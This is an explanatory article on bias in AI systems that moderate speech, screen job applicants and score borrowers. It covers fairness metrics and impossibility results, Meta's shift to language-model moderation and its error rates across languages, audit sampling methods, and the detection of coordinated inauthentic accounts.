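# Bias in AI systems that moderate speech, screen job applicants and score borrowers

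## What these systems do and how to tell whether one is biased

Algorithmic bias occurs when software systematically treats groups of people differently and its purpose does not justify the difference. It matters most in evaluation systems, which score or classify people, or what they say, and so decide or influence what happens to them. Social media companies use these systems to take down posts, employers to sort job applications, and lenders to decide who can borrow and at what price. People were debating what makes an evaluation fair before this software existed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions cannot all hold at once.

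### From a score to a decision

Moderation, hiring and credit systems mostly share one design. The operator picks a target, the thing to predict. Developers collect training examples, past cases with a recorded answer, and use them to fit a model, a formula that turns the facts of a new case into a score. The operator then sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and chooses what happens when a score crosses it. The thresholds below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

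| Case | Target | Training examples | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post | Does it break the hate speech rule? | Posts that reviewers have labelled | 0.9 or more | The post comes down |
| A job application | Would a manager hire this person? | Past applications and hiring decisions | 0.6 or more | A recruiter sees it |
| A loan | Will the borrower default? | Past loans and repayments | 0.15 or more | The lender refuses or charges more |

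People make all of these choices, and bias can enter at any of them. The choice of target, the outcome a model learns to predict, deserves particular suspicion. An employer has a record of whom its managers hired but not of merit, so a model that predicts hiring decisions well will also reproduce the managers' prejudices. This kind of error in the target is called label bias.

A system's confidence threshold can do as much damage as its model. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and the software falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But the company had sold the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), and had put the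 advice to raise them in manuals that its customers did not read.

### Measuring errors and gaps

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 break a rule. Its system removes 90 posts, 72 of which broke the rule. The other 18 are wrongful removals (false positives). The 28 rule-breaking posts that stay up are missed harm (false negatives).

Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that were correct, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of real cases that the system caught, here 72 of 100, or 72%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the system wrongly removed, here 18 of 900, or 2%. The platform could therefore truthfully say that it leaves up 98% of innocent posts, even though one in five of its removals is a mistake. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

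Comparing systems requires knowing what "positive" means in each one. In moderation, a false positive harms the person whose post is wrongly flagged. In a hiring model built to identify good workers, a false positive is a weaker applicant who gets an interview, and the person harmed is the false negative, a good applicant the model rejects.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever their group. Say 100 men and 100 women all get a default-risk score of 0.10. If 14 of the men and only 6 of the women default, the score overstates the women's risk and puts them at a disadvantage.

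The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. An employer that shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.7. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under guidelines dating from 1978. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are tiny. With ten applicants in each group, for example, shortlisting four men and three women gives a ratio of 0.75, and shortlisting one more woman would raise it to 1. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December that the commission had approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines.

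The ratio is popular partly because calculating it doesn't require knowing who would really have done the job well or repaid the loan. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. This is also its weakness, because a tool that selected people at random would pass, given enough applicants. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the 0.8 level and rarely mention whether the tool predicts anything.

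Two legal terms are relevant to all of these measures. Disparate treatment means that the protected trait itself changes the decision, as when a lender approves a man with a credit score of 640 and refuses a woman with the same score because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group and business need does not justify it, regardless of intent. If a lender requires three years at the same address, and 80% of white applicants but only 52% of Black applicants qualify, the ratio is 0.65 and the lender has to show that business need justifies the rule (the legal tests differ between countries). Deleting race and sex from a model's inputs guards against disparate treatment but does much less to prevent disparate impact, because other variables can act as proxies, as a postcode can for race.

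### Why the measures conflict

The modern dispute began with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how both could be true.

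The argument needs one more quantity, the base rate *p*: the share of a group that really has the outcome. In a group of *N* people, a system correctly flags recall × *p* × *N* of them. For each correct flag, precision fixes the number of false ones at (1 − precision)/precision. Divide the false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not have the outcome, and the result is Chouldechova's identity:

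false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Suppose a lender refuses applicants it predicts will default, and its predictions have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.7 in each of two groups, whose default rates are 20% and 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Refused | 175 | 350 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 140 | 280 |
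| Refused, would have repaid | 35 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 35/800 = 4.4% | 70/600 = 11.7% |

A reliable borrower in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be turned away, although a refusal is right exactly as often in both groups. Approval rates come out at 65% and 82.5%, a ratio of 0.79, so the lender narrowly fails the 0.8 level as well. (A real lender would struggle even to draw up this table, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

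The lender can close this gap in false positive rates only by creating another gap between the groups. If it kept precision at 0.8 and reduced group B's false positive rate to 4.4%, recall for that group would fall from 70% to about 26%. In the COMPAS data, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, Chouldechova calculated that the same change would make the system miss around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Letting precision differ between groups often does less harm. One way to do that is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this closely resembles disparate treatment.

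Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the companion result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must have the same average score in every group, and so must people who do not have it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to human judges.

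Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict to selection rates. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of equal selection, equal error rates and calibration. For example, calibration conflicts with equal selection because a calibrated score must average to each group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. They also prove that passing any finite checklist of criteria never certifies a model as fair, because some further criterion will still detect a difference between the groups. They count any statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, which is a very demanding standard. Bias is still worth measuring, even though the theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness.

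It is less settled how much this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They found that if gaps of up to five percentage points are allowed, many combinations of precision and error rates satisfy all the demands at once, provided the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart. The lending example is right at that limit and can just be brought within the tolerance. If precision in group B rises to 84% and recall there falls to 66%, the group's false positive rate falls to 8.4%, and every gap between the groups is about four points. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but the approximation can be fairly loose.

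When Bell and colleagues turned to real datasets, however, they used the true outcomes to search for a set of people whose selection would satisfy the constraints. Finding such a set does not show that a model working from imperfect information would find it too. In some cases no such set existed, as with a German exam in Ukraine where the outcome rate was 27% among rural pupils and under 9% among urban ones.

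Better prediction helps more reliably. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a score which is calibrated over the whole population has a fixed total of unfairness to distribute between miscalibration within groups and unequal scores for people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes the total is

mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − group's share of people without it)

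In the lending example, if a refusal is read as an 80% chance of default and an approval as a 12% chance, the squared error is about 0.12. Group B makes up 67% of the defaulters and 43% of the repayers, a difference of 0.24, so the total is 0.12 × 0.24, or roughly 0.029. Halving the squared error halves the total. An adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from one column to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Because the identity uses net amounts, a harm in one place can cancel a harm elsewhere in the total without helping anyone.

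Base rates can also change when people adjust their behaviour to a classifier's rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes classifiers that achieve both equal error rates and equal precision in this situation. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier can do this only if the base rates end up equal. That is more plausible when people can choose whether to obey a rule than when they default on a loan because they lost a job.

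An unequal false positive rate is therefore not enough to show that a system is biased. But the arithmetic does not rule out bias, because the identity holds for the recorded outcomes whether or not they are accurate.

### Four explanations for an unfair system

Even after a gap is shown to be real, people disagree about what caused it. They commonly attribute it to political capture, biased data or optimisation for control. A more mundane explanation, that the system works badly, deserves equal consideration.

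Political capture means that a government, party or other powerful actor gets a system's rules or enforcement to serve its own interest. The best evidence is a documented demand, followed by a change to a rule or threshold and then a change in whose posts are removed. Different treatment of near-identical posts from opposing camps would also be evidence. Unequal removal counts would be weak evidence. If one camp breaks a rule more often, a larger share of its innocent posts will be removed even with equal precision and recall, for the same reason that reliable borrowers in group B fared worse. Errors that began before the pressure, or that are just as common on topics no powerful actor cares about, count against capture. So does evidence of outside manipulation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes trolls who mass-reported TikTok posts by creators from minority groups to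 trigger automatic removal. To the creators, this would look like censorship by the platform, but the trolls needed no influence over its rules.

Biased data is the broadest explanation, so it is the easiest to assert. It covers label bias, training examples that leave some people out, and proxies. This explanation is more likely if the gap between groups in the model's results resembles the gap in earlier human decisions, and even more likely if the gap shrinks when developers retrain the model on a better-measured outcome. It is less likely if the gap remains after that retraining, or if the gap appeared when someone moved a threshold without changing the data.

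Most error measures rely on labels that may themselves be biased. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem with COMPAS. Courts care about reoffending, but the data record only the offenders whom police identify. In the figures available at the time, US police forces cleared just 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates are wrong, and so is every error rate computed from them. An operator who cites the impossibility theorems in response to a complaint should still provide some evidence that the difference in base rates is real.

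A system is optimised for control when its operator tunes it to increase the operator's hold over the people scored (collecting, steering, excluding) more than to judge them accurately. Evidence for this includes the quantity the model maximises and the figures that decide whether a new version ships. The strongest evidence is that the operator turned down a more accurate version because it brought in less money or gave less leverage. Adopting a more accurate model despite such a loss is good evidence against. Ordinary profit-seeking makes the test harder to apply, since a lender that avoids bad risks is both judging accurately and making money. Optimisation for control therefore adds to the explanation only where accuracy and the operator's interest conflict.

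Clear examples of optimisation for control are hard to find. Hoffmann reports allegations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search rankings to favour their own products, and describes a Starbucks scheduling system that cut costs but left staff with unpredictable hours. However, the marketplaces' alleged victims were competing sellers, and the Starbucks software forecast store traffic rather than judging employees. Hoffmann also thinks Starbucks probably did not mean to cause hardship. These cases make optimisation for control plausible in general, but they do not prove that any particular hiring tool or credit score is designed for it.

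Raji and colleagues make the case for plain malfunction with a review of 283 failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in conditions their makers had not foreseen, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty.

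Malfunction is a plausible explanation if a system does no better than a simple rule or gives the same person a different score on resubmission. High accuracy on new cases, with a gap that always points in the same direction, counts against it. A gap between groups can still be consistent with malfunction because, by Elzayn and Goldin's calculations, an inaccurate model has more unfairness to distribute whenever base rates differ. This is a reason to test whether a system works before arguing about why it is unfair.

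Nobody knows how often malfunction explains the harm AI systems cause. Raji and colleagues picked cases in which the technology had failed, so their count can't be used to estimate that frequency. Hoffmann took a random sample of 200 entries from a public database of AI incidents and linked 89 to AI failure, the most common mechanism by far. But that category includes biased output along with errors and breakdowns, and the database depends on what journalists choose to cover.

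More than one of these explanations can apply to the same system. After the BBC exposed cheating on English tests that foreign students took for British visas, the testing organisation ETS ran voice recognition software on the recordings and classed 97% of all UK tests as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still invalidated more than half. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won. Experts for the two sides put the software's error rate at between 1% and 30%, and Raji and colleagues could not establish whether its makers had tuned it to catch cheats at the expense of honest students. So the software may have worked badly, someone may have set it to exclude people, and the reviewers deferred to it. Better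 voice recognition would have fixed only the first of these problems, and the Home Office would still have been willing to cancel visas on evidence it could not assess.

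## How to measure wrongful removal of legitimate speech

The rate of wrongful removal is hard to measure, even though examples are easy to find. A large platform runs several moderation systems one after another, and each makes a different kind of mistake. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### How a post comes down

Hash matching is one of the oldest automated moderation methods. Software reduces an image or video to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a bank of hashes of banned material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that platforms have used it for many years against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The method is good at recognising copies, so the bigger risk is a mistake about what belongs in the bank. Meta's bank once included a political cartoon of Colombian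 police beating a man with batons, and the software flagged it for removal whenever someone posted it. The Verge (2022) reported that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, which means that this one mistake caused more than 200 wrongful removals. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that it funds to review its decisions, took up the case.

Classifiers score each new post for a kind of violation, such as hate speech. Typically a very high score triggers automatic removal and a middling score sends the post to a human reviewer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told US senators that AI had flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content the company removed, before any human saw it. This is a proactive rate, the share of removed content that software found first, and people often mistake it for accuracy. A classifier that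 flagged every post in Arabic would have a proactive rate of about 100%. Facebook later reported a proactive rate of 94.5% for hate speech, and the Middle East Institute complained that the company had not published success rates for the 40 or more languages its classifiers covered.

A large language model can read a post alongside the written rule, which gives it a better chance of judging satire or new slang correctly. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that in 2025 Meta used language models to clear posts from the human review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. A mistake in that step leaves a harmful post up. Since 2026 Meta has also used more advanced models to enforce its rules, so their mistakes can now remove legitimate posts.

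Human reviewers handle cases that the software can't settle, along with many user reports and appeals. Their decisions become training examples for the next model.

A removal can also count as a strike against the account. A user with enough strikes can lose features such as livestreaming, or the account itself. Platforms sometimes show a post to fewer people without deleting it, which users call shadow-banning. A count of removed posts includes neither penalty, so auditors have to measure them separately.

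### Language models take over from reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June the models were handling about half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a human reviewer. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The June figure is not a share of all moderation, because older software was already making many decisions without human involvement.

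In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said that it would switch to a new model only after the model had consistently beaten the existing systems in testing, and that people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In one early test, the models caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Coverage only means that a system will process a language, and Meta did not say how accurate the models were in each one.

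Meta says that, across all its rules, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The Financial Times reported these figures in June. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which Meta repeated them as its "latest tests". By June, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation, so it is unclear which model the November figures refer to.

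Meta issued that statement in response to employees who had told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of removals wrong in every language. Cutting mistakes by 13% would bring the average down to 8.7%, but that could happen even if the error rate doubled to 20% in languages that make up a tenth of removals, as long as it fell to about 7.4% in the others.

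Meta's tests may miss errors in the smaller languages. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and Meta says that it tests them against its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers misread a dialect, the model can learn the misreading, and the test will count it as correct. This is the same label bias that occurs when a hiring model learns from managers' decisions.

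### What a precision of 91% can conceal

Meta first published global figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the third quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026, which means that about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake.

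Meta also reported the 2025 result as a share of everything people produced on the two platforms, which sounds much better. By that measure, it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. But people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and if the total was 200 billion, that percentage could still mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

These headline figures don't break removals down by language, and doing so could lead to a completely different conclusion. In this invented example, one language accounts for 100,000 of the one million removals.

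| | Removals | Precision | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| All other languages | 900,000 | 95.6% | 39,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 91.0% | 89,600 |

The platform could truthfully report 91% precision, even though half of its removals in the first language are wrong and that language accounts for 56% of all its mistakes.

Averages over time have the same weakness. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a bug had increased false positives by more than 100% for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. The report does not specify how long the bug lasted or whose posts it affected. Suppose a platform normally makes 100 removals a week, ten of them wrong, and a bug adds another ten wrongful removals in one week. Precision that week falls from 90% to about 82%, but precision over the 13-week quarter falls only to 89.3%.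 The quarterly figure would barely show the drop, even if the bad week coincided with an election or a war.

Even with a separate precision figure for each language, users could not tell how likely they are to lose a legitimate post. As with the lender's two groups, two languages can have equal precision but very different false positive rates. The difference could arise because users of one language break the rules more often, or because the platform searches one language much harder for violations.

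Meta also loosened its moderation in January 2025, which could have raised precision and lowered recall. Its precision figures are hard to interpret without an estimate of how much harmful content it missed.

All these numbers depend on the people who label the sample. In the third quarter of 2025 Meta recorded an increase in the prevalence (the share of views) of nudity, violent content and, on Facebook, bullying. It attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labelled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If a platform used similar models to remove posts and to check the removals, both could misread the same phrase, and the mistake would not appear in its statistics.

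Another problem is that precision counts a removal as correct if the post broke the platform's rules, even if those rules are too broad. In 2024 the Oversight Board reported that the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", accounted for more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. The word has several meanings, but Meta treated it as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. If a journalist's neutral report used the word this way, its removal counted as correct. An audit should therefore report separate figures for removed posts that broke no rule and removed posts that broke a rule the auditor considers too broad.

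### Who bears the errors

The best evidence of a gap between languages comes from a review that Meta commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. The review, published in September 2022, examined Meta's conduct during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR had access to internal data and staff, which outside researchers almost never get. It found that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and under-enforced them on Hebrew content. Meta used a classifier to search Arabic posts for hostile speech but had none for Hebrew.

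The review described other causes. Meta did not always send posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who knew the dialect. Wrongful removals added strikes to accounts, which then lost visibility. A contractor put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. The block hid posts about Al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results.

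BSR found unintentional bias with a discriminatory effect, but no intentional bias. Its evidence is good on how the gap arose and weaker on whether anyone intended it, since a review of policies and interviews can easily miss a motive. The missing Hebrew classifier explains much of the difference in detection without any motive. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appeared in posts reviewed by people as well as by software, according to a press account quoted in *Facebook Report*.

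A much more dramatic number comes from the internal papers that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Most people who cite it say that Facebook got harmless Arabic posts wrong 77% of the time. They disagree about who made the mistakes:

| Account | What went wrong 77% of the time |
|---|---|
| Associated Press | Moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content |
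| Middle East Eye | Reviewers incorrectly flagged Arabic posts as terrorist content |
| Lien and Vishwanath | Algorithms misclassified content in the Middle East and North Africa |
| EFF | Algorithms incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content |

The Associated Press's *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021) and Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression* both draw on the leaked papers. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) attributes the figure to an internal document but cites a press report for it. EFF repeated the claim about algorithms in July 2026.

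None of these accounts describes the sample or gives the denominator. Taken literally, the figure is a false positive rate, which would mean that Facebook flagged more than three-quarters of all harmless posts in its third most common language. That is not credible. More likely, 77% of the terrorism flags in some sample were wrong, a precision of 23%. That would still be terrible, but it would describe one rule, before 2021, and possibly a batch of posts that Facebook had picked because they were difficult. Until someone quotes the original table, the number is good evidence that Facebook knew it had a serious problem with Arabic, but it is not a reliable measure of how large the problem was. It should not be treated as the error rate of Meta's current systems.

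The leaked papers are more useful on the cause. Facebook mostly outsourced Arabic moderation to reviewers in Morocco. According to Middle East Eye, many of them falsely claimed to understand all of the language's 30 or so dialects, and knowledge of Iraqi Arabic was "close to non-existent". Retraining a classifier on these reviewers' decisions would not have fixed the problem.

Classifiers can also make more mistakes on some dialects of English than on others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly marked nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about 9% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers also found that people were less likely to label a tweet in African American English offensive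 when the instructions drew attention to the writer's likely dialect or race. So part of the bias came from labellers who lacked context, and better instructions could reduce it. These classifiers are now obsolete, but current models still learn from human labels.

Some legitimate posts get flagged because of their subject. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) introduced a benchmark for how often moderation services wrongly flag text about nine identity groups. The five services tested were generally more likely to suppress such text than other text. The reasons differed by group. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. An auditor who looked only at hate speech removals would miss the wrongly flagged text about disability.

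Newer language models differ in what they classify as hateful. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often reached different decisions on the same sentence, and their decisions differed more for some groups than others. Some treated a slur as hateful almost regardless of context, while others gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. Because the sentences were artificial, the study doesn't measure how many real posts each system would wrongly remove. It shows that replacing one model with another, as Meta has done, can change whose speech is removed even if the written rules stay the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) also compared leading models, but it tested what they would agree to write, which is a poor guide to what they would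 remove.

The hardest cases are low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for training a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), studied the Arabic dialects of North Africa in a series that also covers Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. CDT attributes moderation errors in these languages to sparse, unrepresentative training data and to poor understanding of local culture. A model trained on few examples is more likely to react to a single alarming word and miss that a post is a joke, a quotation or a news report. CDT relied largely on surveys and interviews, which can show how errors happen but can't give an error rate.

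A platform can try to get round the shortage by translating posts into English, but translation introduces its own errors. Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin phrases and their machine translations from a leaked Facebook document, then asked 88 Mandarin speakers about the originals and 175 English speakers about the translations. One phrase meaning "you go die" had become "Monkey". In three of the four cases, more people objected to the Mandarin than to the English, so translation would more often have hidden a violation than created a false one. The exception was a phrase translated as "Die loyal fans", which English speakers were more likely than Mandarin speakers to think broke the rules. Four phrases are far too few for a general estimate, and the two groups also differed in country and in the share of people excluded for careless answers (36% of the English speakers, 12% of the Mandarin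 speakers).

Supporters of language-model moderation can fairly reply that the old systems were also bad at these languages, and that a model trained on many languages may do better than an untrained reviewer using Google Translate. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (2026), by four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), lists better moderation of low-resource languages among the possible benefits. The co-chairs also urge Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

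### How to get from complaints to a rate

Without such results, outsiders mostly collect complaints. After the war in Gaza began, Human Rights Watch asked the public for reports, from any viewpoint, of online censorship of content about Israel and Palestine. *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries. In 1,049 of them, Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful content in support of Palestinians. The other case involved content in support of Israel.

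The report shows that similar posts met similar restrictions in many countries, a pattern that is hard to attribute to a few careless reviewers. But 1,049 to 1 is not a ratio of error rates, because people who follow Human Rights Watch or already suspect censorship are more likely to answer its call, and nobody knows how many legitimate posts on either side stayed up. Human Rights Watch warned that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

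A rise in reported takedowns does not necessarily mean that a platform is removing more. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly average rose about sixfold. Meta may have taken down many more accounts, or more people may have heard of Repro Uncensored. Appeals are also a skewed sample, since users who know that they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. MPR News reported that Facebook had found it was wrong in nearly half of Arabic appeals, but that does not show that half of its Arabic removals were wrong.

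To estimate the rate of wrongful removal, a platform has to draw a random sample from a complete list of its removals over a fixed period. The list should record each post's language, its dialect if possible, the rule applied and the system that made the decision. It has to include posts that the software blocked before anyone saw them.

The platform should then draw a separate sample for each language. In a single random sample of 1,000 removals, a language with 1% of removals would contribute about ten posts. If five of those were mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from 19% to 81%, too wide to be useful. A sample of 400 posts per language gives a margin of error of about five percentage points when precision is 50%, and about three points when it is 91%. To get a correct global average, the platform weights each language's result by its share of removals.

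Checking 400 posts in each of 80 languages isn't especially expensive. It means 32,000 posts, or 64,000 judgements if two people check each one. A team of 20, each making 200 judgements a day, could finish in a little over three weeks. Splitting Arabic into 30 dialects would add 12,000 posts.

It is harder to find the right reviewers, who need to know the dialect and the local politics but not what the platform decided. Mixing in posts that stayed up helps, because a reviewer who sees only removed posts may start to assume that they all broke a rule. Even good reviewers make mistakes that distort the result somewhat. If true precision is 91% and reviewers misjudge 5% of posts in either direction, they will measure it as about 87%. If they misjudge 15% in an unfamiliar dialect, they will measure 79%, and the platform will seem eight points less precise in that dialect even though its true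 precision is the same. The audit should therefore publish how often reviewers disagreed in each language or dialect and have a third person settle the disputes.

To estimate the risk for an ordinary user, auditors also need the total number of posts in each language. Because nearly all posts break no rule, dividing the estimated number of wrongful removals by that total gives approximately the false positive rate. Auditors need separate samples for account penalties and reduced reach, because one wrongful suspension can stop someone from posting for months.

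Outsiders can do only a rough version of this. They could save a random set of public posts in one language and check later which had disappeared. But Meta removes less than 1% of content, so they would have to save more than 40,000 posts to find 400 removals, and they could not always tell whether Meta or the author had removed a post. They would also miss any post the software blocked before they could save it.

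## How to find the coordinated harm that moderation misses

A classifier that judges one post at a time can be accurate and still miss a coordinated campaign. Suppose 400 accounts each write, in slightly different words, that they have stopped trusting a candidate. Any one of these posts could come from a sincere voter. The campaign shows up only when someone compares the accounts and sees that all 400 were created in the same week, post within the same ten minutes and run from six phones that one company pays for.

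Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes two cases. In one, a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages filled Facebook groups with AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts. The scammers told people who responded that they had won a prize and had to pay a fee to collect it. The posts looked like ordinary junk, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate number of the accounts. In the other case, someone mass-produced about 575,000 accounts, mostly in Pakistan, probably for use in later scams. The accounts were almost unused, so a content classifier had little content to assess. One clue was that they had unpronounceable Hindi names, the equivalent of calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK".

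### How network detection works

Investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike. They can't rely on who follows whom, because a covert network may avoid visible links between its accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) discusses this problem.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, start with the reposts, hashtags and links that each account has shared. Sharing something rare is better evidence of coordination than sharing something popular, so they give each item a weight of

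ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a hashtag that 5,000 of them used has a weight of 1.1, and one that ten of them used has a weight of 6.9. An account's profile lists how often it used each item, multiplied by the item's weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their profiles: 0 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they used the same items in the same weighted proportions. Linking every pair with something in common produces a similarity graph.

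Busy accounts share many items by chance, so the next step is to test whether a pair is more similar than chance would explain. The researchers randomly reassign items to accounts 100,000 times, roughly preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. The p-value is the share of these reassignments in which the pair is at least as similar as in the real data. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would rarely produce that much similarity for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but would nearly always produce at least that much for the busier pair (p > 0.9).

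The researchers then multiply the p-values for each pair of accounts, so 0.1 for hashtags and 0.1 for links gives 0.01. They multiply again across all of an account's partners to rank the accounts by how suspicious they are. These products aren't true probabilities, because people who share hashtags often share links too.

Researchers can also look directly for clusters of similar accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts on several kinds of behaviour, including their vocabulary and images, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs. The researchers then examined each group of connected accounts by hand. Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs is easy, but it always flags some accounts, even when none are coordinating.

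The last step is to investigate who runs the accounts. Platforms have a big advantage because they can check devices, sign-up details and payments that outside researchers almost never see.

### How it fails

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine past influence operations. On average, the best version ranked a random operation account above a random ordinary one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The figure was nearly 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34%, worse than chance, for one of the Iranian operations. An analyst facing a new campaign doesn't know how well the method will work on it.

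The method also scores only fairly active accounts. This left about half of the roughly 9,800 known operation accounts without a score, including 82% of those in a Chinese operation. The method would have missed the 575,000 dormant accounts completely. And because the platforms themselves had identified the operation accounts, the test can't show how well the method finds operations that platforms overlooked.

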